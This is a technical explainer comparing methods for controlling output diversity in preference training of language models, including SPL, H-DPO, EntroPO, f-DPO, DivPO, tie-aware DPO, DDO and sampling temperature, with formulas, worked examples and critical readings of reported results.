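The KL penalty gives the same weight, β, to the policy's entropy and to the log-probability of its responses under the reference model. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum and others give the entropy term its own weight, α, and call the method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). They maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) + β · E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

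The optimal policy and the loss become

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y)/α )

L = −log σ( α log( π_θ(chosen | x) / π_θ(rejected | x) ) − β log( π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO, so the change to the code is one coefficient. In the example with responses A, B and C, where only B has a reward of 1, the weights have these effects:

| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy |
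|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The last two policies have almost the same entropy, for different reasons. Doubling β pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which makes A 2.5 times as likely as C. Doubling only α pulls all three probabilities towards each other, so A is just 1.6 times as likely as C.

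The difference is larger when the reference model has a strong bias. Suppose people prefer one response to another 60% of the time and the reference model produces the preferred one 90% of the time. DPO with β = 1 raises that to 93%. SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 lowers it to 65%, close to the 60% rate at which people prefer it.

SPL's optimum can also be obtained by taking DPO's optimum, raising each response's probability to the power β/α, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Slocum and others therefore call the ratio α/β, written T here, a global temperature. It applies to whole responses, whereas ordinary sampling temperature applies to one token at a time.

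They tested this by training Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1 and values of T from 1 to 11. For each of 500 prompts they sampled 16 responses, then plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, including the win rate on Arena-Hard. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine plots, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six. The other methods discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so some of SPL's advantage can be had without retraining.

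The mathematics experiments used 128 answers per problem from models trained on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL solved 10% more than ordinary DPO and 4% more than DPO sampled at a higher temperature. These hard problems are a subset of a 200-problem sample, so the 4% lead may be only a few problems.

SPL's text never became mostly nonsense, even at T = 11, although the formula for the optimum implies that it should. Suppose a random string of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −15 per token. At T = 11 its weight is about e⁻¹³⁶, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e¹⁰⁸² such strings, so nearly all of the optimal policy's responses would be nonsense. The model probably stays coherent because training stops far short of that optimum.

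SPL's loss is also sensitive to response length. DPO's margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, but SPL's is (α − β) times the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If the reference model gives a long chosen response a log-probability of −200 and a short rejected one −40, the starting margin with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 is −16. Training then pushes hard on this pair because of the difference in length, regardless of quality. Dividing the log-probabilities by length, as in length-normalised DPO, would reduce the problem.

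### Using the same split to lower entropy

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* introduces H-DPO, which has the same loss as SPL but mostly the opposite aim. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka wanted a sharper policy, so they focused on values of T below 1. They trained a Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and kept all other settings from the Zephyr-Beta recipe.

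| T | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | – | – | – | – |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 32.4% | 60.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 31.9% | 59.9% |

A T of 1.1 raises entropy by 12%, and a T of 0.9 lowers it by 16%. The best scores are at 0.9 or 0.95, though the gains are small and the GSM8K results vary by about 2 points between seeds.

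These entropies are for a sampling temperature of 1, and the ranking changes when models are compared at equal quality. On MMLU-Pro, Omura and his co-authors varied the sampling temperature and compared models at the same accuracy. The models trained with a lower T had more entropy than DPO in this comparison, because their accuracy fell less as the sampling temperature rose. So a policy with low entropy at temperature 1 can still produce more varied outputs at a given accuracy.

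On the coding benchmark HumanEval, T = 1.1 gave the best chance of at least one correct program when the model made more than 100 attempts. With fewer attempts, less entropy was better.

The main experiments for H-DPO and SPL do not show how plain DPO would have done with other values of β or with less training. A higher β might have produced some of the same variety.

### The same change for coding agents

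Yu and colleagues' EntroPO applies the split to agents that fix software bugs over many steps. It uses α = 0.11 and β = 0.1, so T is only 1.1. If the reference model makes one correct solution 100 times as likely as another, DPO's optimum keeps that ratio and EntroPO's reduces it to 66. Log-probabilities differ by much more for whole sequences of actions, so the same T can change the ratio more.

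In the EntroPO experiments, agents make up to 16 attempts at each bug, and a separate procedure selects one to submit. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model resolved 43.8% after SFT. EntroPO raised this to 49.8% with one attempt and 57.7% with 16. It beat a multi-step version of DPO at every number of attempts, and its lead grew as the number increased.

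One would expect the growing lead if EntroPO preserved useful variety. But EntroPO also won with a single attempt, where variety between attempts can't help, so some of the gain must have another source. Yu and colleagues varied the ratio of α to β and found that performance held up over a reasonable range. Their main comparisons don't include plain DPO with a higher β.

They did try raising the sampling temperature, using the KTO version of the baseline. It never matched EntroPO, and above 0.9 its performance fell.

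### Replacing the reverse KL divergence

Wang and others proposed f-DPO, which replaces the reverse KL penalty with another f-divergence. This is a family of measures, each defined by a convex function f of the ratio u = π/π_ref. The derivation follows the same steps as for DPO. At the optimum, a response's reward equals β · f′(u) plus a constant for the prompt, where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels between the two responses in a pair:

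L = −log σ( β f′(u_chosen) − β f′(u_rejected) )

For the reverse KL, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the DPO loss. For the forward KL, f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u, so the margin becomes β(1/u_rejected − 1/u_chosen), which behaves very differently from DPO's margin.

With β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability unchanged, DPO reaches a margin of 3 when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 30. The forward-KL version reaches it after a fall of only 3.4, so the pair's weight drops much sooner, which limits drift. However, making the chosen response more likely can add at most 0.1 to the margin, so the forward-KL version learns mainly by making rejected responses less likely.

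Wang and others also consider α-divergences, which lie between the reverse and forward KL. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* reports that, in their study, moving towards the forward KL increased diversity but reduced performance, and notes that the study did not take sampling temperature into account. A higher β is an equally important control here, because when rewards take only two values, the forward and reverse penalties have the same set of optimal policies.

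### Choosing pairs that favour rare answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and others proposed in 2025, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. The developer samples several responses to a prompt and sorts them into good and bad. The chosen response is the rarest good one, and the rejected response is the most common bad one.

Suppose ten samples contain six copies of one good answer, one copy of another good answer, two copies of a bad answer and one copy of a different bad answer. DivPO trains the model to prefer the good answer that appears once over the bad answer that appears twice. Over many prompts, this favors rare answers among the acceptable ones. The drawback is that DivPO can choose a rare answer that is barely good enough over a better, more common one.

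### Learning from ties

Developers usually discard pairs whose responses are about equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, keep them and label them as ties. They replace the Bradley-Terry model with one of two older models that allow for ties, one by Rao and Kupper and the other by Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper version, with m as the DPO margin,

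P(chosen wins) = σ(m − a)

P(tie) = (e²ᵃ − 1) · σ(m − a) · σ(−m − a)

The paper sets a to log 3, or 1.10, so two equally good responses tie half the time. The loss on a clear preference is then the same as offset DPO's with a fixed offset of 1.10. The loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69, and rises to 2.17 at a margin of 3. Training on ties therefore keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's.

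Chen and colleagues first added near ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner. In translation and summarisation, the resulting policies stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained without the ties, but usually did worse at the task across a range of KL divergences. The tie-aware losses avoided this drop. The experiments measured KL divergence, not diversity, so they don't show how much variety the ties preserved.

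### Agents with several successful routes

Preference data for agents usually lack comparisons between two successful attempts. Ko and colleagues address this with Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), which collects new data and adds a term to the loss:

1. Take a successful attempt and return to a step partway through it.
2. Ask a stronger model for up to three different actions at that step.
3. Let the stronger model continue from each action, and record whether it succeeds.
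4. Train with the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of a success and a failure.
5. For pairs of successes, train towards a target ratio, which is the square root of the reference model's ratio.

If the reference model makes one successful action 100 times as likely as another, the target ratio is 10. With β = 0.1, this is equivalent to the more common action winning 44% of its comparisons with the rarer one, so a finite margin minimizes the loss.

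Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on two grid-based games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They gave every method the same data from steps 1 to 3, so only the loss or the choice of pairs differed. Coverage is the number of distinct successful routes divided by the number of attempts. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 except where the table gives another value.

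| Method | Tasks solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO, temperature 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DivPO-style pairs, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO-style pairs, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao-Kupper | 65% | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 60% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DDO is the only preference-trained model in the table that beats the SFT model's coverage without a higher temperature. Raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 brought its coverage almost level with DDO's and lowered its success rate by only one percentage point, which doesn't fit Ko and colleagues' description of temperature as recovering coverage "by sacrificing success". At nearly equal coverage, DDO's success rate is 9 percentage points higher than DPO's.

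Coverage also rises with success, because only successful routes count. Per solved task, DPO at temperature 1.5 appears slightly more varied than DDO.

Some of the results come from few trials. In WebShop, DDO succeeded 36% of the time and DPO 26%, a difference of five purchases in 50 sessions. To test recovery on BabyAI, Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful attempt and let the model continue. DDO recovered 75.2% of the time and DPO 69.7%, but with at most 120 attempts per method, the gap could be due to chance.

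The comparison is also a weak test of DivPO. Each set of candidates had at most four actions, all different by design, which left little room to choose rare successes over common ones.

On BabyAI, a target that gave every successful action the same probability did worse than the square-root target, solving 87% of tasks with a coverage of 0.48, compared with 92% and 0.52. Ko and colleagues found that varying β made little difference for DDO, but they don't report the same test for DPO. Producing DDO's data also requires a much larger expert model and an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out many real tasks.

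### Raising the sampling temperature

Sampling at temperature t divides every logit by t before the softmax. This raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely.

Raising the sampling temperature makes responses more varied, but it doesn't restore the reference model's distribution. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.9999. If each response is a single token, a temperature of 5 lowers this to 0.78, but A is then only 1.2 times as likely as C, compared with 2.5 times under the reference model.

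In longer text, raising the temperature also affects tokens that should stay predictable. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.99, and 10,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.01 equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the chance of a wrong token from 1% to 34%. A temperature high enough to change a story's plot will therefore also cause misspellings. Slocum and others saw this when they asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1, the model often reused the same name for the doctor, and at 1.4 it produced many non-words.

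Restricting the choice of tokens can help. Top-p sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Ko and colleagues used a p of 0.95 in their main runs, and their agents choose from a limited set of actions. Both restrictions may help explain why a temperature of 1.5 did so little harm.

### Asking for several answers at once

When a user sends the same prompt ten times, the model samples each answer independently, so the most likely answer can appear ten times. If the user asks for ten different answers in one prompt, the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. Preference training may help with this, since labelers would probably mark down a list that repeats itself. But the answers depend on their order, and later ones may be worse, so ten items from a list aren't equivalent to ten independent samples.

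DPO can train a model directly to give varied answers if each response in a pair is a list of answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) used pairs in which the preferred list contained differently worded answers with the same meaning and the rejected list contained near copies. They wanted to detect false answers, which are easier to spot when a model's samples disagree. Before training, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same output ten times for about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

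After DPO on these lists, Llama's false answers became easier to detect on all three question-answering datasets. On TriviaQA, the chance that a false answer had a higher disagreement score than a true one rose from 77.8% to 81.6%. For Mistral 7B, detection improved on two datasets and got slightly worse on SQuAD. The results show that DPO can increase variety when the pairs reward it, but they are not evidence that the answers themselves improved.

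### Fine-tuning on the variety one wants

Developers who have samples from the distribution they want can train on those samples directly. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues did this by using ordinary SFT to train four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large social surveys and human solutions to programming problems.

Before this training, the ratio of the models' matching rate to people's was well above 1 for three of the four models on the surveys. On programming, where a similarity score replaces exact matches, some models were above 1 and others below. With enough survey data, all four models ended close to 1, about as varied as people. On programming, SFT moved the models towards 1 from both directions. A model with a ratio below 1 is already too diverse, so a method that adds entropy would move it further from the target.

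Training errors can push the ratio either way. If people split 50–50 and the model gives 60–40, two of its answers match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people. If people split 90–10 and the model gives 70–30, its answers match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of KL(target ‖ model), so a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 10 percentage points.

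The ratio can be 1 even when the model favors different answers from people, because a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split have the same matching rate. SFT also teaches the model the mistakes in its examples, and it needs many human answers to the same questions, which are scarce outside surveys and programming sites. The experiments measure how far the model's variety is from that of people and have no DPO baseline, so they can't establish whether SFT keeps more quality than the other remedies at the same level of diversity.
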